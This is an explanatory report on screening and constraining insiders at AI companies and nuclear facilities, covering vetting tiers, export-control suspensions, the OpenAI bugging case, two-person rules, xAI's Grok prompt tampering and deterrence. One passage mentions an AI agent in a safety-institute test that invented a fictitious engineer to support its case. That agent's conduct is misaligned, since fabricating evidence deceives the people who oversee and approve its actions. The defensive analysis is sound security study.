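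The draft gives every job a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access it gives to protected models and critical security systems. Vetting, monitoring and personal obligations increase with the level.

| Level | Vetting | Obligations and monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) | "Private SF-86" form, new check every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks, account audits |
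| SenL-2 | Private SF-86 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86 | Must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside jobs |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86, interviews with the employee and referees | Must also give notice of travel and accept two-person approval of critical steps |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | As for SenL-4, new check every 13 months | Special custody rules, restrictions after leaving, intensive monitoring |

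The private SF-86 copies the government's security clearance form, but an employer can check the answers only against sources a private company may lawfully use. Federal investigators can compare a list of foreign contacts with intelligence files, but an AI company cannot, so it mostly has to take the list on trust.

Repeat checks every 13 to 18 months are much more frequent than the questionnaire that cleared government contractors fill out every five years. A move to a more sensitive job or an alert from monitoring also triggers a new check. But the interval between checks is only five months shorter at the top level than at the bottom, so most of the extra protection at the top would have to come from the interviews and the monitoring.

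Sorting jobs by level limits the number of loyal people who fall under serious suspicion. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 50 of whom can reach the weights, and its screen wrongly flags 16% of loyal people, like the polygraph in the National Research Council's example. Screening everyone would flag about 800 loyal employees, while screening only the 50 would flag about 8, few enough for an investigator to look into each one properly.

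A weakness of the plan is that even SenL-1 employees fill out the form, so an AI company would hold thousands of files as sensitive as the federal ones that intruders compromised in 2015.

Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited", which is partly why they also propose that two authorized people approve any operation on the weights. They suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers, and they leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. They are also unsure how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether the monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

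All of this is still a proposal, and no company appears to have adopted the five staff levels. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, puts current best practice at AI companies below SL5 and predicts that, without a change of course, companies will automate AI research before they reach it. According to MATS, a research training program, the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies, but these test the buildings and machines rather than the staff levels.

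### The government's offer of help

In early June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and running joint security tests.

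The offer addresses the main gap in the SL5 draft, because the agencies hold the records that companies lack. But it is brief and voluntary, and it leaves out how the vetting would work, who would pay for it, and what an employee could do about a mistake. The 120 days ran out in early October. It is unclear whether any agency has since begun to vet a company's staff.

That autumn, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, not to vet their staff. One of its leaders also heads the office that helps set the rules for vetting federal employees. Technology executives agreed to voluntary standards that provide for independent auditors, but as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* describes them, the standards cover how AI systems behave, not the people who run them.

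NSPM-11 also requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract gives the company a reason to supervise its engineers, but it would not stop an engineer who had already decided to break the rules. A technical barrier might, such as having the government run its own copy of the model, but it would also stop the company from withdrawing a model it had come to consider dangerous.

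### The access suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, about a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any country, or to release either model to any foreign person, even one inside the United States.

According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. It also had to cut off its own foreign employees. After about two weeks of negotiation, the department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access.

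The letter applied the US "deemed export" rule to two whole models. Under this rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Chipmakers and defence contractors have worked with the rule for decades, but they usually apply it to particular designs or documents.

For 18 days, every foreign employee lost access, regardless of how long they had worked there or what the company knew about them. Some of them probably helped find and fix faults in those models, so the security measure may also have weakened supervision for a time.

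The settlement covered only these two models, and the government could do the same with the next model. According to a report cited by Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US companies from the most advanced models, but left the idea out of a June executive order because the industry objected.

### Nationality or contacts

The case for judging by nationality is partly practical. An employer can check nationality on a passport, but learns about foreign contacts mainly from the employee, and a spy will not disclose them. Governments also have more power over their own citizens. They can threaten relatives at home, and a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An employee who means no harm might therefore face pressure that a colleague from another country would not.

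Defenders of the approach can also point to real cases. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee whom prosecutors had accused of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets on behalf of China.

Nationality, though, is a weak way to find spies. Suppose that 3 in 10 employees are foreign nationals, 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy, and 4 out of 5 spies are foreign nationals. A foreign national would then have about a 1 in 375 chance of being a spy, so being one is weaker evidence than a failed polygraph. The rule would also miss the one spy in five who is not a foreign national. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, for example, were both born in the United States.

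American companies would also lose many of their best people under the rule. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to figures that Just Security cites. The share at risk is smaller, because some of them are now US citizens and an export rule would not affect them. But China is recruiting hard, and researchers who leave because they cannot do their work take their knowledge with them.

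A person can also become a US citizen without any change in their relatives, friends or debts. US export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, although many have closer ties abroad than a student who arrived at age ten and never got a green card.

The alternative is to examine a person's contacts and conduct. Just Security cites a provision in the US arms export rules under which nationality alone does not bar access to defence technology. Employers may look for, among other things, "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business ties, and other signs that the person might pass technology on. SEAD-4, the federal guidelines for security clearances, covers many of the same concerns.

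This is fairer, but it can become a nationality test in practice. Almost every immigrant with living parents has continuing contact with nationals of another country and travels there regularly. The useful, narrower questions are whether the contact works for a government, whether money or a job offer is involved, and whether the employee disclosed the contact when asked. Asking them of everyone with sensitive access also covers American-born employees who are secretly paid from abroad.

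Just Security recommends matching the depth of each check to the employee's access. Most employees would be checked only for immigration status and against government blacklists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also have their contacts reviewed, and the few who could move the weights or disable the safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation. The company would also log staff prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs, since a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

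Some restrictions would remain. The licensing exceptions for partner countries do not cover Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while it is pending. For weapons technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so a company might have to exclude them from tests that try to get weapons designs out of a model. That would be a much narrower loss than Anthropic's foreign staff suffered in June.

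Judging people by their contacts and conduct is better than judging them by nationality, though nationality can be a reason to ask questions. This approach relies on the employer being able to find out about those contacts, which is harder for a private company than for the government.

### California's law on investigative reports

Most frontier companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates reports that employers commission from outside investigators. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, obtain written consent, and let them request a copy.

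Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking applicants for foreign influence, because an applicant should not see a counterintelligence assessment. The concern is reasonable, since a spy who read the report would learn which contacts the investigators had found and which they had missed. A spy who knew in advance what the inquiry covered could also prepare for it, or withdraw and apply elsewhere.

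The law's disclosure rules make an exception for a report that an employer seeks because it suspects an employee of wrongdoing. A company can therefore investigate a suspect without telling them, but it cannot secretly commission reports on all its applicants.

Just Security proposes that the government do the sensitive part of the vetting, keep the intelligence to itself, and give the company only a recommendation about access. Alternatively, Congress could override the state's procedures for a few defined AI jobs. Either change would make checks harder to evade, but would also make their mistakes harder to correct. Most of the people flagged would be loyal, and some would be flagged because of a shared name or an out-of-date record, errors they could correct if they saw the report. People who lose a government clearance can at least appeal. A secret recommendation to a private employer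 would need a similar appeal, perhaps before an official who can see the intelligence and question the employee.

### The recorder in the conference room

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with using, or trying to use, a hidden device to record conversations. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

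The charge against Alfozan concerns eavesdropping, and nobody has accused him of tampering with a model. OpenAI saw no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. They found it during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that draws on the Financial Times. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says the recorder was installed on about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted.

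The room had no camera at the time. Footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near it about half a dozen times that month, although he was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI used its own models to study the device, added a camera to the room and informed the FBI. Prosecutors allege that the new camera filmed him entering and checking behind the television. They also say that he left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in another room. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

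Prosecutors described his links to Saudi Arabia in their first long filing. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, a member of the Saudi royal family had been urging him on WhatsApp to join a Saudi AI venture, and he had agreed to leave once his OpenAI shares vested. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. Prosecutors also allege in the filing that he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build an encrypted recorder. A judge refused him bail on 19 October because he might flee.

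In November prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence that he was a spy, a foreign agent or a thief of trade secrets. But days later, on 23 November, they reported finding dozens of recordings from OpenAI on his computer, sorted by date and renamed by subject, many of which discussed "what may be trade secrets". According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, he had apparently uploaded some of them to an online storage service and photographed a confidential document about a business partnership.

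The judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond on 24 November, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports. He must wear an ankle monitor and obey a curfew. His lawyers deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. They plan to ask for a later trial date, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

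Prosecutors date the recordings to about three weeks in September, but the device that staff found had apparently been in place for only two days. If both accounts are right, someone had been recording meetings for weeks before the company noticed.

### Whether a check at hiring would have caught it

Vetting would probably not have ruled out Alfozan, even if every allegation against him is true. He had no criminal record, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and was applying for citizenship. OpenAI paid him $385,000 a year and gave him $2.2 million in shares when he joined in July 2025, so debt was not an obvious risk. Nobody has suggested that he used a false name or invented his career.

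A form like the SF-86 would have asked about foreign travel and contacts. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that, according to his lawyers, he had travelled to Saudi Arabia and back 20 times in five years. That would draw an investigator's attention, but four trips a year are unremarkable for a well-paid man visiting his home country. His links were hardly secret either, since the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer. A thorough interview could have raised conflicts of interest and perhaps led to limits on work that involved Saudi Arabia, but it would not have justified turning him down.

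Rescreening would also have been poorly timed. Under the SL5 draft, an employee who joined in July 2025 would be rescreened in August 2026 at the top level and in January 2027 at the bottom, while the recordings date from September 2026. The draft's duty to report foreign contacts would have been more relevant, because an engineer who expects to leave for a state-backed competitor has a conflict of interest even if he plans nothing illegal. But that duty begins at SenL-3 and relies on self-reporting.

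A rule based on nationality would not have singled out Alfozan in practice. Although he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, nobody would have written a rule for Saudis alone, and a rule for all foreign nationals would have flagged many of his colleagues. The export controls of June 2026 would presumably not have applied to him, since he was a permanent resident.

His searches might have been a better clue. Prosecutors allege that he repeatedly asked an internal AI tool about meeting rooms, calendars, and OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Few engineers with no role in those meetings would do that, just as few FBI agents would search for a Russian dead drop. The searches may have an innocent explanation, because he had hosted a discussion that the Saudi communications minister attended that month. A security officer who saw the searches could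 have asked him about them.

One arrest is too little evidence to estimate how many similar cases exist, though Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told Mint that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". The arrest does suggest that physical searches and cameras find things that personnel files do not, and both would work equally well against an employee of any nationality.

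### Complaints about internal access

The arrest did not surprise some former OpenAI employees, according to a Reuters report that The Indian Express published in November 2026. Five people familiar with the company described years of internal warnings that its controls were lax enough for foreign governments to obtain sensitive information fairly easily, and said some of those warnings reached the board.

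Their main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared store. Anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The store's size and disorder used to give some protection, but an AI agent can now search it for whatever a thief wants. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on services that many employees could read, and three people said it had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools.

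OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store doesn't contain the weights or critical details of its models. It now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive research. A spokesperson said its recent actions, including the response to the recorder, showed that the security program was "doing its job".

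Both accounts may be largely accurate. The critics were anonymous, and some of their complaints date back to before late 2022, while OpenAI was mostly describing the present. OpenAI had already tightened its controls by mid-2025. Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that it installed fingerprint scanners and limited how many employees could learn about new products and algorithms. But one of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026, which it would not have needed to do if it had solved the problem. Former researcher Will DePue, who left that April, argued that competition makes AI leaders put speed ahead of security.

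Broad access weakens vetting, because the company has to trust everyone who can open the shared store. If 3,000 people can read it and 1 in 1,000 is disloyal, about three disloyal people have access. Cutting the number of readers to 300 would lower the expected number of disloyal readers to 0.3, even if the company got no better at judging character. No test described so far could reduce the risk by 90%.

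Outsiders can use the same access. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a model from Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared code. They reported what they found, and OpenAI thanked them. The employees had done nothing disloyal, so more thorough vetting would not have kept the intruders out.

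## Limiting what any one operator can do

An employer that cannot tell which operator is compromised can still limit the harm any one operator could do. The same limits work against an outsider who takes over a loyal employee's account, as the researchers from Hacktron AI did at OpenAI. Because the limits apply to everyone, the employer can impose them without accusing anyone.

### How the limits work

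The two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in a critical action. It is routine in handling nuclear weapons, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards require three people, according to Matthew Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). In the underground launch centres for US Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. For the rule to work, each person must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, and the equipment should stop either of them from finishing it alone.

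Separation of duties means that different people control different steps of a process. *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a RAND study for the Energy Department, describes a man at a US naval aviation depot who both ordered aircraft parts and controlled their movement. For several years he stole one part every two weeks for a criminal organization, which sold the parts to Iran. If someone else had counted the stock, the count would soon have stopped matching the records.

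An employer can also restrict each operator's access to what the current task needs, and end it when the task ends. An engineer repairing one server might get permission to change that server for two hours, after which the permission expires automatically. Expiry matters because many saboteurs, like those in the Carnegie Mellon study, attack after they have left their jobs. Expiry would not close a backdoor that an employee had built earlier.

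Tamper-proof logs record who did what in a form the operator cannot alter. A computer can send each entry immediately to a second machine that other staff control. It can also attach to each entry a short code calculated from the one before, so that changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. The codes reveal tampering but don't prevent it, and somebody still has to check the logs. One woman in the RAND study diverted Social Security payments to herself for years because nobody carried out the required audits.

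Physical seals on containers of nuclear material do a similar job, but they can be easy to defeat. Bunn and Sagan cite a test of 120 types of seal in which the testers could defeat every type without detection by the usual inspection, in about five minutes on average and with materials from a hardware store.

Reviewing a change before it takes effect can prevent harm that a log would only help to find afterward. At a nuclear plant, a second qualified worker can check that a technician has reopened the right valves before the equipment goes back into service. Inspection is useful whatever the cause of the fault. In 2012, engine coolant turned up in the oil of an emergency diesel generator at the San Onofre plant in California, and the generator would have failed if the plant had needed it. The company found evidence of possible tampering, but it could repair the generator without first establishing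 anyone's intent.

A company can combine these limits when an engineer wants to change a chatbot's instructions. The engineer writes the new text but cannot publish it. A colleague reviews it, and the software blocks any text the colleague has not approved. The new version first goes to a small share of users, while staff monitor the chatbot's answers and can restore the old version. A log records who wrote the change and who approved it.

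### The arithmetic of pairs

Suppose operators work in pairs and one operator in 1,000 is compromised. If the partners' loyalties are unrelated, the chance that both are compromised is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. In practice, a compromised operator may recruit or bully a partner, or the same grievance may affect both. If a compromised operator's partner has a 10% chance of being compromised too, the chance that both are compromised is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000.

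| Who must take part | Chance that all of them are compromised | Expected number among 10,000 such posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One operator | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Two, independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| Two, with a 10% chance that the second follows the first | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Two, with a 50% chance that the second follows the first | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| Three, with a 10% chance at each step | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

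A pair with the 10% link is ten times safer than one operator alone, though a hundred times riskier than an independent pair. The linked pair prevents 90% of the cases without flagging any loyal people, which compares well with a polygraph even at its sensitive setting, but the employer has to pay for a second person each time.

A saboteur who can choose whom to approach is more likely to find an accomplice than the table suggests. If each of five colleagues had an independent 10% chance of agreeing, the chance of at least one agreeing would be 41%. Each approach also creates a risk of being reported that a saboteur working alone doesn't take, but a colleague who refuses may not report it. In one airline robbery that Hoffman and colleagues describe, an employee who had backed out of the plot accepted $10,000 to keep quiet. An employer can limit the saboteur's choice by assigning partners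 from a rota.

### How often insiders work together

Bunn and Sagan report that conspiracies among insiders made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. The RAND study, which they cite, has a higher count. Of its 62 crimes, 12 (19%) involved only insiders acting together, and another 8 involved several insiders working with outsiders, for a total of 20 (32%). All of these shares are too high to assume that colleagues become criminals independently of each other. If they did, at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a thief's partner would hardly ever be a thief too.

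These percentages measure the share of known crimes in which more than one insider took part. They can't replace the 10% in the pair calculation, which is the chance that a second operator will join in when the first is compromised and the job requires two. The database omits anyone who gave up because no colleague would help. Many of its crimes needed only one employee, so the thief had no reason to recruit another. The researchers also chose cases that resembled possible nuclear crimes, and none of the organizations had security equal to a nuclear facility's. The true figure for a reactor or an AI company could be well above or below 10%.

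Only 2 of the 12 insider conspiracies needed a particular second person. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that in most of the 12 the conspiracy "served as psychological reinforcement", with the conspirators encouraging each other to do something that one of them could have done alone. Two people who have shared a shift for years may therefore be a riskier pair than two who barely know each other. The researchers thought that rotating supervisors would probably have prevented many of these crimes.

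One of the 12 incidents took place at a commercial nuclear power plant, where two former Navy men damaged fuel to draw attention to what they said was unsafe storage. Both had passed thorough screening, including the MMPI, a personality test. Together, they would also have satisfied a rule that required two people.

Nuclear security specialists seem to underrate the danger of insiders working together. In a survey that Bunn helped conduct, most of the experts considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

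The rule can also fail when it is not enforced or when loyal colleagues help someone get around it. A Nevada bank did not enforce its policy that no employee could open the vault alone, and a supervisor emptied the vault at night. At an armoured-car company in Chicago, a guard persuaded the two colleagues on duty with him to leave, then let in six accomplices. A bank manager hid illegal transfers by using his tellers' terminals and identification numbers, so that on paper several people had taken part. The tellers had handed them over because he was the manager.

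### Sagan's argument against adding people

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who later wrote the guide to insider threats with Bunn, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. His argument applies to anyone an organization adds as a backup, including people who check each other's work.

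One of his three reasons is that an extra component can introduce a fault that disables everything. A second aircraft engine helps if the first one stops, but each added engine might also catch fire and destroy the plane. Adding guards similarly raises the chance of including an insider. If 1 guard in 1,000 is compromised, a force of 5 has about a 0.5% chance of including one, and a force of 20 has about a 2% chance.

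People also make less effort when they expect others to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking. Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, meaning that people take more risks when they feel better protected. Norman adds that dedicated workers defeat any safeguard that gets in the way of the job, for instance by propping open a locked door.

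In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard has a 75% chance of success, and each additional guard lowers every guard's individual chance by 15 percentage points. Together, two guards would have an 84% chance of success, but five would have only a 56% chance, and six would have no chance.

Bunn replied that the result depends on how each new guard is assumed to affect everyone's effectiveness. If each one instead reduces it by 15% of its previous level, the chance of success rises to about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, the chance rises to nearly 100% and stays there until the force is much larger. No public data showed which version was closest to reality. Bunn also noted that a small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and that one traitor among 20 guards matters much less in a fight than one among five. But he agreed that hiring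 in a hurry can make things worse, because exhausted guards work longer hours and employers relax their background checks.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought the dangers had been overstated. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing security force. Extra insiders made the policy backfire, and shirking made that worse, but overcompensation alone did not. The simulation is weak evidence about real guards, because Ghaffarzadegan assumed that the organization's capacity to supervise them stayed fixed as their number grew. Sagan later said, on a panel recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), that the exchange had shown him and Bunn how little good empirical work existed.

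Sagan's warning applies most strongly when each new person can do the dangerous thing alone. If 20 engineers can each change a model's instructions, there are 20 chances that one of them is compromised. Requiring two of them to agree prevents a single compromised engineer from making the change. Shirking remains a problem, since the engineer who writes a change may be careless, expecting the reviewer to catch mistakes, while the reviewer trusts the writer. An employer can test for this by occasionally submitting a deliberately faulty change and seeing who approves it.

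A pair is about twice as likely as one person to include somebody compromised, who can obstruct the work by refusing to agree. A dangerous step should therefore require both people to agree, but either should be able to stop the system alone. For example, requiring two signatures for an emergency shutdown would make a reactor more dangerous than requiring none.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

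In February 2025, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's head of engineering said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. The company reversed it.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's instructions again, and the chatbot began to mention claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized modification, as it had in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement in which xAI admitted that its review process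 for such changes "was circumvented in this incident."

xAI did not disclose how the person had got round the review or who it was, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* notes. Nor did it explain what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The motive is also unknown, so the change may or may not have been sabotage.

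The company announced three changes. It began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that outsiders could comment on every alteration. It promised new checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. It also set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

If xAI's account is accurate, it already had a suitable rule in May, and someone was able to ignore it. A review that staff can skip relies on the honesty of the person it is supposed to check. The new checks would fix this only if the software enforced them on everyone, including the administrators who run it. Companies often keep an override for emergencies, and a sensible one would alert several people as soon as anyone used it. Publishing Grok's instructions is useful because people who do not work for xAI can check them, but only if the published text is the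 text Grok is using.

That July, an update to another part of the code brought old instructions back into use, and Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours. xAI blamed a mistake, not a rogue employee. A reviewer who read only the instructions could have missed the change, and a saboteur could make the same kind of change on purpose. Companies therefore need to review every piece of code that can alter what the model receives.

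All of these changes had obvious effects, and users noticed quickly. Both users and a monitoring team might miss a change that made a chatbot slightly less accurate on one subject, so review before publication matters most for subtle changes.

### Which compromised operators the limits stop

These limits work best against an operator who acts alone, whether they joined as an infiltrator or turned later. Of the 62 RAND crimes, 42 involved only one insider. A rule that actually required two employees would have stopped those insiders or forced them to look for a partner. It would do less against a foreign intelligence service that can place two people on the same team, and it would not stop an infiltrator from learning whatever the job reveals.

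The limits also work well against illness, because a colleague is unlikely to share a delusion. After the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation regulator recommended that two crew members stay in the cockpit at all times, then in 2016 left the decision to airlines. A flight attendant sitting beside Lubitz might have opened the door to the captain. But the rule only required a second person to be present, so Lubitz could still have set the autopilot without anyone's consent.

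Coercion is harder to stop, since attackers can threaten both partners, as the Northern Bank gang did. An employer can make this more difficult by choosing the second person at the last minute or using someone at another site whom the attackers cannot identify. A lock that delays the action for several hours gives colleagues or the police time to notice something is wrong.

Two-person approval is weakest against deception and persuasion. If both people rely on the same forged email, the pair offers hardly more protection than one person, and an AI system they both consult could mislead them both. The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test invented a German engineer to support its case, and a similar fake could pose as the second approver. The system therefore has to verify the second person's identity, and that person has to check the request against a source the first person did not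 supply.

These limits can't prevent every kind of harm. A two-person rule can stop an operator from doing something, but it can't make anyone do a job properly, so it does little about a technician who deliberately neglects a valve. It is impractical for remote staff who must respond to a car within seconds, and for air traffic controllers when there are too few to fill the shifts. It is also a weak restraint on a company's leaders, because if a reviewer refuses to approve a harmful change, they can appoint one who will.

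## Whether dismissal or imprisonment is enough

When an operator gets past all these limits and damages a system, most people want the employer to fire that person or a court to send them to prison. Many saboteurs deserve both. But dismissal or prison is a sufficient response only if five things are true:

1. Investigators find out who did it.
2. The punishment discourages other operators from doing the same.
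3. The danger ends when the operator leaves.
4. Somebody can undo the harm.
5. The operator alone was at fault.

### The saboteur nobody found at Doel

On 5 August 2014, somebody at the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium opened a valve by hand and drained the lubricating oil from the Doel 4 reactor's steam turbine. The valve lets staff empty all 65,000 litres into a reservoir if there is a fire. The turbine ran dry and seized, and the reactor shut down automatically. The damage did not reach the nuclear part of the plant. BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster, reports that the saboteur had turned round the sign on the valve so that it still read "closed", and puts the cost of repairs and lost output at nearly €140 million.

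Federal prosecutors took over the case because terrorism was a possible motive. Investigators concluded that an employee or contractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area had opened the valve. They could not narrow down the suspects much further because there were no cameras near the valve and the badge system did not restrict workers to the areas their jobs required. One witness described a white man in dark clothing, wearing glasses or safety goggles. Police waited more than five years to release a composite portrait, according to The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that the investigating magistrate ended the inquiry after seven years without formally charging anyone. The authorities closed the file in 2022.

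Alex Polfliet, a Flemish energy specialist, argued in a 2024 book that the plant had a wider security problem. Somebody had twice tried to sabotage pumps there in the weeks before the valve was opened. Two employees had left for Syria in 2012 to join Islamic State, and about 60 people reportedly lost their jobs at the plant on security grounds in the months after the sabotage. BRF points out that none of this proves who opened the valve, and that nobody claimed responsibility. The plant may have removed the saboteur without knowing it, or it may have dismissed about 60 people who had not done it and kept the one who had.

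The Belgian nuclear regulator therefore had to make the plant safer without knowing whom to keep out. It required a second person to check every operation visually and ordered more cameras and a new badge system, according to Dierick (2015), in *Stand van zaken van de veiligheid van de Belgische kerncentrales*, a report to the Belgian parliament. Electrabel, which runs the plant, also put extra locks on major installations and closed some areas to staff, according to its statement *Doel 4*. The reactor restarted on 19 December 2014, after 600 people had worked on the repairs. The new measures apply even to a saboteur nobody has identified, and the cameras and badges should make any future saboteur easier to identify.

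Doel kept unusually poor records of who went where, and saboteurs who use computers often leave more evidence. But nobody knows what share of saboteurs investigators never identify.

### Whom punishment deters

Punishing one operator might still protect a system by deterring others. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a choice in which the offender compares the gain with the expected penalty, the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity.

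Suppose an angry engineer would accept up to half a year in prison to wreck the employer's database. If one such saboteur in ten goes to prison for four years, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 4, or 0.4 years, and the engineer goes ahead. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of prison raises it to 0.8 years, which is enough to deter the engineer. Longer sentences look cheaper, because a legislature can double a sentence without hiring more investigators.

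However, most people care less about the distant future than about next year. Suppose the engineer gives each year in prison only 70% of the weight of the year before. Four years in prison then weigh about as much as 2.5 years at full weight, and eight years about as much as 3.1.

| Chance of prison | Sentence | Expected penalty if all years count equally | Expected penalty if later years count less |
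| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4 years | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 8 years | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 4 years | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 1 year | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Doubling the chance of prison is just enough to deter this engineer, but doubling the sentence no longer is. A one-year sentence that six in ten saboteurs would serve deters more than an eight-year sentence that one in ten would serve.

Research on real offenders supports the same conclusion. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the chance of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment, and that making long sentences longer deters very little. Nearly all the evidence concerns common crimes such as theft, because sabotage by operators is too rare to study in this way. But the likely reasons also apply to operators. Few people know what sentence a crime carries, and someone who expects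 to get away with it has little reason to find out. At Doel, a camera might have helped the police in a way that a harsher law would not.

Operators have more to lose than most offenders, including a good salary and perhaps a licence, so the threat of dismissal probably deters many of them. But it can't deter someone who has already been dismissed, and more than half of the saboteurs in the Carnegie Mellon study attacked after they had left.

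Penalties cannot deter some operators. Andreas Lubitz, who crashed the Germanwings airliner, intended to die. A committed ideologue may accept prison for the sake of the cause, and an agent of a foreign state may expect to be abroad before anyone notices. A coerced operator has to compare a possible prison sentence with a threat to kill their family. A longer sentence would hardly change that choice, but it would give the operator another reason to hide what happened. A deceived operator doesn't know they are doing anything wrong.

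### Davis Lu's kill switch

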